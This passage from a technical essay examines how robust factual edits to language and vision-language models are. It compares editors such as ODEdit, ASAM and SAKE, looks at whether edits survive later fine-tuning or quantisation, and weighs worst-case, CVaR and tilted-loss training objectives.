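Perturbation size had little effect on generality. *Beyond Binary Edits* tested five perturbation budgets on captions, from 0.00001 to 0.1, and generality stayed between 85.76% and 86.23%. The five scores show no clear trend, although the paper says generality rises and then falls as the budget grows. With a budget a hundred times smaller than the default, generality was 85.98%, still 1.8 points above training with original samples only. If the benefit came from finding the worst point in a region, the size of the region should matter. By contrast, increasing the weight on the alignment loss from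 1 to 15 raised generality from 83.29% to 87.04%.

ASAM's largest gain came after many edits. After a hundred edits on E-VQA, it raised WISE's generality from 34.90% to 50.90% and text locality from 88.76% to 99.23%. But it lowered image locality from 7.33% to 3.38%, and from 9.91% to 5.72% on captions.

Those last figures were already very low. In this paper's tests, WISE on BLIP2 preserves only 9% of unrelated answers about images after a single edit. That makes the generality score hard to interpret, because an editor that changes nearly every answer about an image may get rephrased images right without distinguishing in-scope inputs from unrelated ones. On E-VQA with BLIP2, plain fine-tuning scored 100% for generality and 64.79% for image locality, well ahead of WISE with ASAM on both, although its text locality was 6 points lower. But on captions, plain fine-tuning scored zero for generality.

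ASAM costs little. Running time rose by about 5% on BLIP2 and 33% on MiniGPT-4, and memory use by less than 1%.

The two papers' results can't be combined to determine which method is better. Most baseline scores are identical in both papers, but the scores differ for WISE and MEND, the two editors that both papers build on. WISE's text locality on BLIP2 and E-VQA is 40.94% in Su and colleagues' results and 100% in *Beyond Binary Edits*. MEND's generality on MiniGPT-4 captions is 74.60% in Su and colleagues' results and 59.60% in *Beyond Binary Edits*. That 15-point difference between two runs of the same editor is larger than any single-edit gain in generality from either method.

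### The missing worst-case score

*Beyond Binary Edits* includes one small test that fits its definition of robustness. The paper takes an edit about a picture of a pizza, perturbs the image and text in ten ways, and checks whether the model still mentions pizza. WISE failed on three of the ten perturbations and WISE with ASAM failed on none, so only the edit made with ASAM met the all-members criterion. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is a single illustrative example.

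MMEdit is poorly suited to distinguishing worst-case from average performance across rephrasings. Each of its training instances has one rephrased text and one rephrased image. If the test instances have the same format, an edit's worst result on each kind of rephrasing is the same as its average.

No editing paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to report success on the worst phrasing of each edit, or to name the worst group's success as its target. The closest is *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025), which scores edits separately with no context and with three kinds of preceding text, linked to the subject, the old answer or the new answer. An edit succeeds only if the model's output, up to 50 tokens long, contains the new answer and never mentions the old one. Readers can get a worst-group mean by taking the lowest of the four scores.

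*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) tests edited models with prompts built to make them return to their old answers. Most editing methods with strong standard scores were still vulnerable to these prompts. But the usual measure is still a mean. *MetaKE* (2026), for example, averages over the paraphrases of each edit and then over edits.

Other recent editors aim for robustness by training on a wider or better-chosen set of inputs, without a maximum in the objective. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* had already compared training with and without paraphrases in 2021. SAKE, from Scialanga and colleagues, treats a fact as a distribution of paraphrases and logical implications. It collects the model's last-layer activations for the old and new versions of the fact, then fits a linear map that gives the old activations the mean and covariance of the new ones.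 Since means and covariances are averages, an unusual phrasing has little influence on the map.

SAKE may also miss that phrasing when somebody uses it, because the map applies only to prompts whose representation lies within a set distance of the centre of the training examples. A prompt outside that distance gets the old answer, however good the map is. Scialanga and colleagues show that increasing the distance raises generality and lowers locality. SAKE's worst case may therefore depend more on this scope test than on the training loss.

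*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) addresses how several edits to the same subject can leave a model unable to use the new facts when the prompt varies. Its editor, RoSE, combines gradients instead of optimising point by point. *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, September 2026) trains an editor on paraphrases and on hard out-of-scope prompts about the same subject, so that it learns when to apply an edit. The editor's remaining errors are concentrated partly in paraphrases it misses. It is an open question whether a worst-case loss over the same training paraphrases would reduce these misses.

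### What a fair comparison would need

ODEdit and ASAM each change several things at once, including the training inputs, the loss and, for ODEdit, the number of steps. Testing whether worst-case training helps would require keeping the editor, model and perturbation family the same while separately varying how the variants are generated and which loss the update lowers. The variants could come from random perturbations or from a search on the model as it is being edited, and the update could lower either the mean loss over the variants or the largest one. Comparing the four combinations would separate the benefit of finding harder inputs from the benefit of concentrating on the hardest. The comparison should also include ordinary paraphrase training, the simplest alternative.

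The versions being compared must use the same total computation, not just the same number of steps. A one-step search needs roughly one extra forward and backward pass per variant, so the random version should get about twice as many variants, or more training steps, to match it. A fair baseline for ODEdit applied to MEND would be MEND trained with the same three risks for as long as ODEdit, but without the variation penalty. Each version should also get the same amount of tuning, because ASAM's results depend so much on the alignment weight.

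As with group DRO, some of the average version's losses must still be well above zero when training ends. Otherwise, a tie with the worst-case version would provide little evidence about harder families.

Locality should be about equal across the versions, because an edit can easily gain generality by applying too widely. Each edit also needs several phrasings that were not used in training, so that the worst result can differ from the average. Fu and Barez provide an example from outside model editing. They tested fine-tuned models on 100 queries, each with ten paraphrases that GPT-4 wrote and people checked, and reported the average, best and worst results across the paraphrases. Their baselines included plain fine-tuning and fine-tuning with added paraphrases. Adversarial training raised the worst-case win rate by 0.5 to 4 points compared with plain fine-tuning.

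Detecting an effect of that size takes many edits. On E-VQA, ASAM scores 93.97% with adversarial variants and 92.00% without them. If each edit has one test phrasing and the two versions are tested on separate sets of edits, each set needs about 1,300 edits before this 2-point difference is twice its standard error. Testing both versions on the same edits would probably reduce that number. Both papers repeat the training with five random seeds, which measures how much the results vary between runs but doesn't make up for a small or unrepresentative set of edits.

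## Training an edit against the worst change to the weights

ODEdit and ASAM vary the input but keep the edited weights fixed. Later fine-tuning, compression or editing changes those weights and can undo an edit that held under every rewording of the input.

### How later changes move the weights

Fine-tuning follows the gradient of a new task. If Orvane never appears in the new data, no term in the loss preserves "Lena Marsh", and the edit survives only if the training happens not to change it.

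Quantisation rounds every weight to a coarse grid. With a grid spacing of 0.01, 0.312 and 0.314 both round to 0.31, so an edit that raises a weight from 0.312 to 0.314 is lost. Raising a weight from 0.314 to 0.316 changes its rounded value from 0.31 to 0.32, which enlarges the edit from 0.002 to 0.01. If the weights are spread evenly between grid points, an increase of 0.002 pushes about one in five over a rounding boundary, so rounding preserves the edit on average but adds noise.

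Pruning sets some weights to zero, usually the smallest ones, to save memory or computation. Later edits often change the same few matrices, as in the long runs of ROME edits that Wang and colleagues tested.

### How many edits survive fine-tuning

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) made 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits to four language models (GPT-J, GPT2-XL, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), mainly with MEMIT and AlphaEdit. They then fine-tuned the models on 170,000 commonsense questions, either by updating all the weights or by using LoRA or DoRA, which freeze the original weights and train a small low-rank addition to them. The table shows the percentage success on the edit prompts after 1,000 edits from ZsRE.

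| Model | Editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After DoRA | After updating all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

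Updating all the weights barely lowered edit success on GPT-J but erased most of the edits on Llama-2. Success rose slightly for MEMIT on GPT2-XL, because some edits that had failed at first began to work. The share of edits that survived also fell as more edits were made. On GPT-J, LoRA lowered MEMIT's success by 10 points after 100 edits, 15 after 1,000 and 30 after 10,000.

The three fine-tuning methods are hard to compare because the models learned more from some than from others. On the commonsense tasks, unedited GPT-J scored 37% after an update of all the weights and 64% after LoRA, so edits to GPT-J may have survived the full update partly because the model learned less from it. Llama-2 also learned less from the full update than from LoRA, yet the full update erased more edits, which suggests that it damaged the model more generally.

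Cheng and colleagues argue that catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old knowledge during new training, is unlikely to be the cause, because edited models still did well on the commonsense tasks after fine-tuning. But the models had just learned those tasks, so good scores on them can't rule out the loss of older knowledge. It would be better to check whether unedited facts disappeared at the same rate as edited ones.

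A net success rate can also hide lost edits if other edits recover. The paper therefore defines an edit flip ratio, the share of successful edits that fail after fine-tuning. This is the right quantity to measure, but some of the reported values are impossible. For 10,000 CounterFact edits made to GPT-J with MEMIT, success after LoRA is 94.34%, so at most 5.66% of edits can have flipped, but the paper reports a flip ratio of 22.39%.

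Cheng and colleagues tested which layers developers can fine-tune without losing their edits, using AlphaEdit on Llama-2 and CounterFact. After 100 edits, edit success was 98% when they fine-tuned all layers, 66% when they fine-tuned only the edited layers, and 72% when they fine-tuned only the others. After 1,000 edits, the figures were 90.55%, 57.8% and 60.3%. They conclude that fine-tuning either set of layers alone removes more edits than fine-tuning all layers.

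That would be surprising, and it probably comes from a mistake in the table. The two all-layer figures, 98% and 90.55%, are identical to the paper's results for GPT2-XL after DoRA. The main results for Llama-2, with the same editor and dataset, are 61% to 66% after 100 edits and 52% to 57% after 1,000. If those are the right figures for comparison, fine-tuning only some layers removes no more edits than fine-tuning all of them, and may remove slightly fewer. The experiment still suggests that freezing the edited layers doesn't protect an edit, since many edits were lost when only the other layers changed.

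### The worst nearby weights

An editor can try to prepare for such changes by requiring a low loss throughout a neighbourhood of the edited weights. Let $L(\theta_e)$ be the mean loss over the edit's training prompts, including any penalty for locality. The worst-case objective over weight changes of length at most $r$ is

$$\min_{\theta_e}\;\max_{\|d\|\le r}\;L(\theta_e+d).$$

This has the same form as min-max training over inputs, except that the search is over weights. The usual way to solve it is SAM, which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). They aimed to make image classifiers more accurate on new images, since a model in a flat region of the loss often does better on data it hasn't seen.

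SAM replaces the search with a formula. Write $g$ for the gradient of $L$ at the current weights. For a small change $d$,

$$L(\theta_e+d)\approx L(\theta_e)+g^\top d.$$

The product $g^\top d$ is never larger than $\|g\|\,\|d\|$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and reaches that value when $d$ points along $g$. The worst change of length $r$ is therefore approximately the normalised gradient times $r$:

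$$\hat d=r\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

Each training step then has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ at the current weights.
2. Move to $\theta_e+\hat d$ and compute the gradient there.
3. Go back to the original weights and take an ordinary step with the second gradient.

The method needs two gradient computations per step instead of one, so it takes about twice as long. It also leaves out the gradient term that arises because $\hat d$ changes with the weights. By Danskin's theorem, this would make no difference if $\hat d$ were exactly the worst change, but $\hat d$ is only an estimate, so the resulting gradient is approximate. In an early experiment by Foret and colleagues, however, test error was higher with the term included.

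A loss with two weights shows what the second gradient adds. Let the loss be $\tfrac12(100a^2+b^2)$, which is steep in $a$ and shallow in $b$. At $a=0.01$, $b=1$, the gradient is $(1,1)$, so ordinary training changes both weights by the same amount. With $r=0.1$, SAM computes its second gradient at about $(0.081,1.071)$ and gets about $(8.1,1.1)$. Its step therefore changes $a$ more than seven times as much as $b$.

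On CIFAR-10, SAM reduced a network's test error from 2.2% to 1.6%, even though Foret and colleagues gave the ordinary runs twice as many passes over the data and counted the better score. In a separate test, SAM lowered the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix from about 24 to 1.0, so the solutions were much flatter.

One gradient step can miss much of the worst case near the end of training. Foret and colleagues also trained networks with multi-step searches and measured how far each search could raise the training error within the radius. On CIFAR-10, the rise was 0.17 with one step and 2.26 with five (apparently in percentage points). Test error was 2.77% with either search, so one step was good enough for their purpose. But the rise that the one-step search missed is the main concern for an edit that has to survive changes to the weights.

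### What a random-noise test misses

The average-case alternative is to add random noise $d$ to the weights and minimise the expected loss. It needs only one gradient per step, because drawing noise takes almost no compute. But in a model with many parameters, random noise and the worst change of the same length can have very different effects.

Suppose training has reached a minimum, where the gradient is zero. The increase in loss then depends on the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives:

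$$L(\theta_e+d)-L(\theta_e)\approx\tfrac12\,d^\top H d.$$

The eigenvalues of $H$ measure how sharply the loss curves along different directions. The worst change of length $r$ puts all its length along the direction with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$. A random change of the same length spreads itself over all $k$ parameters, so each direction gets $r^2/k$ of the squared length on average. Adding up the contributions gives the trace of $H$, the sum of its eigenvalues:

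$$\text{average increase}=\frac{r^2\,\mathrm{trace}(H)}{2k},\qquad\text{worst increase}=\tfrac12\,r^2\lambda_{\max}.$$

With a million parameters, a trace of 1,000, a largest eigenvalue of 100 and a radius of 0.1, the average increase is 0.000005 and the worst is 0.5, which is 100,000 times as large.

If the Orvane edit starts with a loss of 0.05, random noise of this length leaves the probability of "Lena Marsh" at 0.95, while the worst change lowers it to 0.58. At a radius of 0.2, the worst change adds 2.0 to the loss and lowers the probability to 0.13, while random noise still adds only 0.00002 to the loss.

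Repeating the noise test doesn't help, because no feasible number of draws would produce a random change that raises the loss by even a tenth of the worst increase. Such a change would need about a tenth of its squared length in the few steepest directions, where a random change normally has a few millionths. Fine-tuning the model on the predecessor's name, however, moves the weights in the very directions that make "Lena Marsh" less likely, so an edit can pass thousands of noise tests and still be easy to erase on purpose.

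The same arithmetic affects comparisons of the two kinds of training. Foret and colleagues found that perturbing the weights along the gradient gave better test accuracy than perturbing them at random by the same length. *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) also found that random directions don't work in practice. But in the million-parameter example, random noise of the same length barely changes the loss, so training with it is almost the same as ordinary training. The noise would have to be about 316 times as long to raise the average loss by 0.5. Both findings are about training a whole network, and neither paper measured whether an edit survives.

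The choice of objective can determine which edit the editor makes. Suppose one version of the Orvane edit has a loss of 0.05 and the Hessian above, and another has a loss of 0.10, the same trace, and a largest eigenvalue of only 1. At a radius of 0.1, the first version has the lower average loss under noise, because the noise adds almost nothing to either loss. The second version has the lower worst-case loss, at 0.105 compared with 0.55 for the first.

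### What fine-tuning and rounding actually do

Ordinary fine-tuning follows a gradient, so its direction isn't random, but it need not be the worst direction because fine-tuning isn't optimized to erase the edit. Suppose it moves the weights by 0.2, with 1% of the squared length along the steepest direction. The part along that direction raises the loss by 0.02, compared with 2.0 in the worst case. But fine-tuning can move the weights by more than 0.2. If it moves them ten times as far in the same overall direction, the part along the steepest direction raises the loss by 2.0.

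Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted the models' hidden states more than editing did, and in directions nearly at right angles to the shifts caused by the edits. This is some evidence that fine-tuning does not simply reverse an edit. If it did, the two shifts would point in opposite directions, and the weights would move back along the line that Brown and colleagues used for interpolation. Some of the erased edits are also consistent with this. After an edit that moved the engraver Laurent Cars's employment from Paris to Philadelphia, the fine-tuned model answered London, neither the new answer nor the old one.

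The training data also affect how many edits survive. Cheng and colleagues repeated six of their tests with HotpotQA, a dataset of factual questions that take several steps to answer. In five of the six, fewer edits survived than after training on commonsense questions, by up to 14 points. The comparison is small, but the result would make sense if learning new facts disturbs old ones more than learning to answer multiple-choice questions does.

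Quantisation is closer to random noise. If the rounding errors behave like independent random numbers, spread evenly over half a grid step either side of zero, the expected increase in loss for a grid spacing of $s$ is

$$\frac{s^2\,\mathrm{trace}(H)}{24}.$$

With a spacing of 0.01 and the same trace of 1,000, that is only about 0.004. Yet the total length of the rounding error is about 2.9, because a million small errors add up. A ball large enough to contain it would also contain changes that destroy the model, and no edit could be robust to all of them. The worst-case ball is therefore a poor description of rounding. A developer who knows which quantisation or pruning method will be used can apply it to the edited model and check the answers.

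### Choosing the region

A single radius for the whole network treats every weight alike, although the typical size of a weight differs from layer to layer. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), the other origin of worst-case training over weights, sets the limit separately for each layer. With $w_l$ the weights of layer $l$, $v_l$ the change to them and $\gamma$ a small constant, the rule is

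$$\|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|w_l\|.$$

The paper gives a second reason for a relative limit. ReLU units pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so in a network that uses them, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 doesn't change any output. After this rescaling, a fixed radius would allow a smaller relative change in the first layer and a larger one in the second. The rescaling would also change the eigenvalues of the Hessian, so a "flat" edit in one model isn't necessarily safer than a "sharp" edit in another.

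AWP was motivated by a large gap in ordinary adversarial training, where an image classifier was robust on 84% of its training images but only 43% of its test images. AWP finds the worst change to each image and the worst change to the weights for the whole batch, then lowers the loss with both changes applied. An editor could do the same with prompts and weights, which would match the situation where a developer fine-tunes an edited model and then gives it to users who reword their questions.

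A flat loss is useful only if it is also low. In the same paper, stopping adversarial training early gave the flattest loss of the methods compared, but not the best robustness on test images, because the model hadn't learned enough. An edit can fail in the same way. If an unedited model's loss is equally high at all nearby weights, the loss is perfectly flat, but the model still gives the old answer.

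A radius that is too large also does harm. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that small weight perturbations improved a classifier's robustness to altered images, while large ones reduced it considerably. The paper's explanation is that the network uses capacity to withstand changes to the weights and has less left to withstand changes to the images. An editor that changes a single matrix would probably reach this limit sooner. It might protect the edit from later training only by making it so strong that unrelated answers change.

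With several edits in one batch, somebody also has to decide whose worst case counts. For $n$ edits with losses $\ell_i$,

$$\max_{\|d\|\le r}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i(\theta_e+d)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|d\|\le r}\ell_i(\theta_e+d).$$

The left side is a search for one change that harms the whole batch, as a real fine-tuning run would. But a change that ruined only the Orvane edit would barely raise the mean loss of a large batch, so the search would favor other changes. The right side uses a separate search for each edit, which protects single edits better but takes more computation. Foret and colleagues compared searches over larger and smaller groups of images and found that smaller groups tended to give more accurate models.

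### Sharpness-aware pretraining

The best evidence that flatness protects a language model comes from training the whole model. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models with either SAM or AdamW, a standard optimiser. They then fine-tuned or quantised the models and measured how much their loss on the pretraining data rose.

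For a model with 60 million parameters, fine-tuning on computer code raised that loss by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by 0.1 after SAM. The comparison is fair because both models had learned the code equally well. When Watts and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits, the loss rose by 0.14 for an ordinary model trained on 24 billion tokens and by 0.08 for one trained with SAM. With much longer pretraining, SAM reduced the damage from rounding by a factor of two to three. It also reduced the damage from Gaussian noise, again most clearly in the models trained for longest.

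Using SAM throughout pretraining would take a great deal of compute for a large model, so Watts and colleagues also tried using it only at the end. They took a model with one billion parameters that had already seen 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, with or without SAM. The SAM model started slightly behind, with an average benchmark score of 42.9 against 43.2. After further training on three datasets, its score had fallen by 31% less (MetaMath), 22% less (StackMathQA) and 35% less (Tülu-3) than the ordinary model's. SAM did not help on a fourth dataset, about music. After 4-bit quantisation, the SAM model's loss in score was 40% smaller.

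These gains apply to changes that SAM never searched for. Watts and colleagues explain them with the same quadratic formula as above. If fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta$, the damage is roughly

$$\tfrac12\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature along the direction that fine-tuning actually took. They measured $\kappa$ for the 60-million-parameter models and found it lower after SAM. The formula usually overestimated the damage, especially for ordinary models with long pretraining, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

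It is less clear that the worst-case objective causes the benefits. In theory, SAM lowers the largest eigenvalue only when each step uses all the training data. With very small batches it is thought to lower the trace, which determines the average effect of random noise. Watts and colleagues used small batches and expected SAM to lower the trace. They also got similar benefits without inner maximisation, by raising the peak learning rate or shortening the final phase in which the learning rate falls. The results are therefore stronger evidence for flat solutions in general than for training against a maximum.

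An edit usually trains on all of its few prompts at every step, so the theory for full batches might fit it better. The doubled computation also matters less for an edit. It remains a serious obstacle for pretraining, so Geetika and colleagues propose reusing the gradient from the previous step to choose the perturbation. Their method needs $T+1$ gradients for $T$ steps, while a version that computes fresh gradients needs $2T$.

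### From whole models to single edits

None of this work tests sharpness-aware training on a factual edit. Cheng and colleagues measure how many edits survive but don't try an editing method designed to withstand later changes. Watts and colleagues prepare the model for later changes to protect the knowledge it gained in pretraining, but they never edit a fact. Their results suggest that a flatter model might lose less of its other knowledge when edited, which would help locality, but they don't show whether the new fact would survive fine-tuning.

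The closest application is in unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model. A short round of further training can often bring the knowledge back, so Fan and colleagues (2025) used sharpness-aware training to make the removal hold when the weights change. A worst-case objective suits that problem well, because someone trying to recover the knowledge trains the model directly towards it. Most developers who fine-tune an edited model are not trying to undo the edit, so ordinary edits could benefit less.

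Trying SAM on edits would be easy for any editor that trains weights by gradient descent. With ROME, the only place for it is the choice of the vector $v_*$. Suppose a later change $D$ hits the edited matrix. The subject's vector $k_*$ then retrieves $v_*+Dk_*$ instead of $v_*$. If $D$ can be any matrix whose entries have a total squared size of at most $r^2$, then $Dk_*$ can be any vector of length at most $r\,\|k_*\|$. An editor could therefore choose $v_*$ to keep the loss low for every vector within that distance, using the same two gradients per step as SAM. (This is approximate, since the matrix also processes the other words in the prompt.)

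Such an edit would be prepared only for changes to its own matrix. Cheng and colleagues lost edits even when the edited layers were frozen, which suggests that this isn't enough. The search would also have to include the other layers, and computing gradients for all of them takes much more memory than ROME normally needs.

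## Objectives between the average and the worst case

Protecting an edit against every change in a family involves a tradeoff that may not be worthwhile if most of those changes never happen. The best measurements of this tradeoff come from image classifiers, for which researchers have compared average and worst-case training for years. They have also tried intermediate objectives, which use only the worst few percent of changes or include every change but give the hard ones more weight.

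### The price of the maximum

The most visible drawback of adversarial training is lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. In experiments by Robey and colleagues, it lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.38% to 84.38% on CIFAR-10, by about three points on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and by 0.2 points on MNIST. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) reports a drop from 74.61% to 54.50% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

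In model editing, the counterparts to clean accuracy are reliability on the edit prompt and locality. A single prompt is easy to fit, so worst-case training would probably reduce locality rather than reliability. The drops in WARDEN's harmless score are consistent with this, but they come from refusal training.

The inner search can stop at a local maximum, and it also takes time. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of robust training methods, measured 3 seconds per pass over CIFAR-10 for standard training and 30 seconds for adversarial training.

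Worst-case training can also need more data. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2022) builds on a proof by Montasser and colleagues that some model classes are easy to learn in the ordinary sense but not robustly. A learner that must choose a model from such a class may never find a robust one, however many examples it sees. In the PRBench tests, the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack was 25 points higher on training images than on test images. An editor has only a few training prompts, so a worst-case edit could easily work on those and fail on others.

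Robey and colleagues object mainly that optimizing for the worst case focuses on changes that hardly ever occur. They argue that a few rare perturbations, which fill a tiny part of the allowed region, cause most of the loss in performance. This argument is more convincing for camera noise than for prompts, because people who doubt an answer don't choose their words at random. Prompts that express doubt may also look rare only because the benchmark's writers included few of them.

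### When the average is the right objective

Suppose a company's enquiry system gets 10,000 questions a month about who runs Orvane, and each wrong answer takes someone two minutes to correct. The company knows from its logs how often people use each phrasing. The model samples its answers according to their probabilities.

Editor C makes "Lena Marsh" practically certain on every phrasing except one, where her probability is 0.01. That phrasing accounts for 0.1% of the questions. Editor D gives her a probability of 0.9 on every phrasing. C leads to about 10 wrong answers a month and D to about 1,000. Yet D is better when judged by maximum loss, which is 0.1 for D and 4.6 for C.

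The average is right in this case because the company knows the mix of questions, and because the errors are equally costly and add up. The total cost is the number of wrong answers times two minutes, whichever phrasings they fall on. If some errors cost more than others by known amounts, the company can weight each phrasing by its cost and still minimise an average. (It should average the cost itself if it can, since mean log loss is only a stand-in, as Editors A and B showed.)

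These conditions often fail. A news story about the predecessor could change the mix of questions overnight. An application that puts every question into the same template uses only one phrasing, so an average over many phrasings is a poor measure of how well the edit works for its users. Errors don't add up if the first one causes most of the harm, as when a wrong name ends up in a signed contract.

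### Quantile loss, CVaR and the tilted loss

Three objectives between the average and the maximum are in common use. The first two need a tail share $s$, such as 5%.

The quantile loss is the smallest loss level that no more than a share $s$ of phrasings exceed:

$$q_s=\min\big\{u:\Pr_{d\sim P}[\ell_d>u]\le s\big\}.$$

CVaR is the mean loss over the worst share $s$. It can be computed as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_s=\min_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha+\frac1s\,\mathbb{E}_{d\sim P}\big[\max(\ell_d-\alpha,\,0)\big]\Big\},$$

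where the best $\alpha$ is the quantile loss. The second term adds the average excess above it.

The tilted loss, or log-mean-exponential, has a parameter $t>0$ instead of a tail share:

$$\frac1t\log\mathbb{E}_{d\sim P}\big[e^{t\ell_d}\big].$$

The tilted empirical risk is the KL-penalised objective with temperature $\tau=1/t$, so raising $t$ moves it towards the maximum loss. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) links it to the older entropic risk.

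Editor A has a loss of 0.05 on 98% of phrasings and 4.0 on the other 2%, while editor B has a loss of 0.20 on every phrasing. The last column of the table shows how common A's bad phrasings must be before the objective favors B.

| Objective | Editor A | Editor B | B wins when bad phrasings exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.129 | 0.20 | 3.8% |
| Quantile loss, 5% tail | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5% |
| Quantile loss, 1% tail | 4.0 | 0.20 | 1% |
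| CVaR, 5% tail | 1.63 | 0.20 | 0.19% |
| CVaR, 1% tail | 4.0 | 0.20 | 0.04% |
| Tilted loss, $t=1$ | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.32% |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 0.20 | 0% |

A quantile isn't affected by failures rarer than its threshold. At a 5% tail, A scores 0.05, and would score the same if the bad phrasings didn't exist or had a loss of 400. In this example, the 5% quantile is less sensitive to rare failures than the mean is. Training an editor on it doesn't reward fixing the bad phrasings, and could make them worse for a small gain on the others. A 1% tail reveals the failure, but choosing between 5% and 1% requires knowing in advance roughly how rare the failures are.

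CVaR at 5% includes the bad phrasings, which make up two fifths of the worst 5%. Its value, 1.63, is also the mean loss that A would have if those phrasings rose from 2% of the mix to 40%. In general, CVaR over the worst fraction $s$ is the largest mean loss over all mixes in which no phrasing is more than $1/s$ times as common as before. CVaR is therefore a form of DRO, and a 5% tail protects against increases of up to twentyfold.

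Under the tilted loss with $t=1$, A's bad phrasings get about 51% of the weight, although they are 2% of the mix. According to *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020), raising $t$ never increases the maximum loss of the best solution and never decreases its average loss. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) proves properties of this kind for generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression but not neural networks.

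A large $t$ makes training harder. Li, Beirami and colleagues show that the largest curvature of the tilted loss eventually grows in proportion to $t$, so gradient steps must get smaller. Their algorithms took two to three times as long as ordinary training. Robey and colleagues fairly object that $t$ is also hard to interpret. The person who has to approve an edit can understand "the worst 5% of phrasings" but probably not "$t=1$".

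### Probabilistically robust learning

Robey and colleagues start from the adversarial risk and replace the worst loss around each input with a quantile. For a classifier $h$ and random perturbations $\delta$, their objective is

$$\min_h\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[q_s\big(\ell(h(x+\delta),\,y)\big)\Big],$$

where the quantile is over $\delta$ alone. If the loss simply counts errors, this minimises the share of inputs on which more than a share $s$ of perturbations cause a mistake. At $s=0$ it is the adversarial risk, except that it ignores perturbations with zero probability.

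They also say that $s=1/2$ gives the average when the perturbations have a symmetric distribution, such as a uniform one. This doesn't follow, because the losses need not be symmetric even if the perturbations are. If $\delta$ is uniform between $-1$ and $1$ and the loss is $\delta^2$, the mean loss is 1/3 and the median is 1/4.

The quantile is hard to minimise by gradient descent, so they train on CVaR, its tightest convex upper bound. CVaR is an upper bound because it averages the losses at or above the quantile. But the bound can be loose. For Editor A at 5%, the quantile is 0.05 and CVaR is 1.63, so training on CVaR would aim to reduce the loss from a failure that the quantile ignores.

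For each image in a batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw 20 random perturbations and compute their losses.
2. Raise $\alpha$ if more than a share $s$ of the losses are at or above it, lower it if fewer are, and repeat several times.
3. Update the network using only the perturbations with losses above $\alpha$.

Finding the best $\alpha$ is a convex problem in one variable, which is much easier than searching for the worst perturbation. But the algorithm can only use the perturbations it draws. With a 5% tail and 20 draws, the estimated CVaR is the largest of the 20 losses. For Editor A, about two thirds of these samples of 20 would contain no bad phrasing. Fresh draws at every step would eventually include one, but a fixed list of 20 prompts might not.

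Robey and colleagues tried values of $s$ from 0.01 to 4 and were surprised to find that larger values tended to give more robustness to random perturbations. They suggest that small values may have made training unstable.

A tail share can't exceed 1, but the algorithm still runs if $s$ is set higher. Step 2 then always lowers $\alpha$, because the share of losses above $\alpha$ is at most 1. Once $\alpha$ is below all the losses, step 3 weights all 20 perturbations equally, which is ordinary training on the average. If the published results used an $s$ of 1 or more, they are evidence for averaging over random perturbations, not for CVaR.

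### What the theory assumes

Robey and colleagues prove that, in one setting, robustness to most perturbations costs almost no accuracy. The data come from two spherical Gaussian classes with opposite means, the classifier is linear, and the perturbations are uniform in a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ that is smaller than the length of each mean. The best classifier behaves as if an adversary could move each class mean towards the other by a distance $v_s$. With $d$ the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function,

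$$v_0=\varepsilon,\qquad v_s\approx\frac{\varepsilon\,\Phi^{-1}(1-s)}{\sqrt d}\quad\text{for }0<s\le\tfrac12.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and in that many dimensions a random perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the one direction that matters. At $s=1\%$, the effective adversary therefore has only about 4% of the original radius. This requirement is so weak that meeting it reduces accuracy very little. Random weight noise nearly always misses the steepest directions of the loss for the same geometric reason.

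An embedding ball has the same geometry, so an edit could hold at 99% of the points in the ball and still be easy to break. In a list of 100 phrasings, however, the remaining 1% is a single prompt that somebody might type.

In their second result, they construct a class of models for which worst-case learning needs more examples than ordinary learning, while probabilistically robust learning needs about as many as ordinary learning. They don't show that neural networks are such a class. Raman and colleagues, by contrast, prove that for every $s$ below 1, there is a very simple class (it can't even label two points in all four possible ways) from which no learner can reliably pick a model that is robust to most perturbations. For any learner, there is a data distribution on which its error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though the class contains a perfect model.

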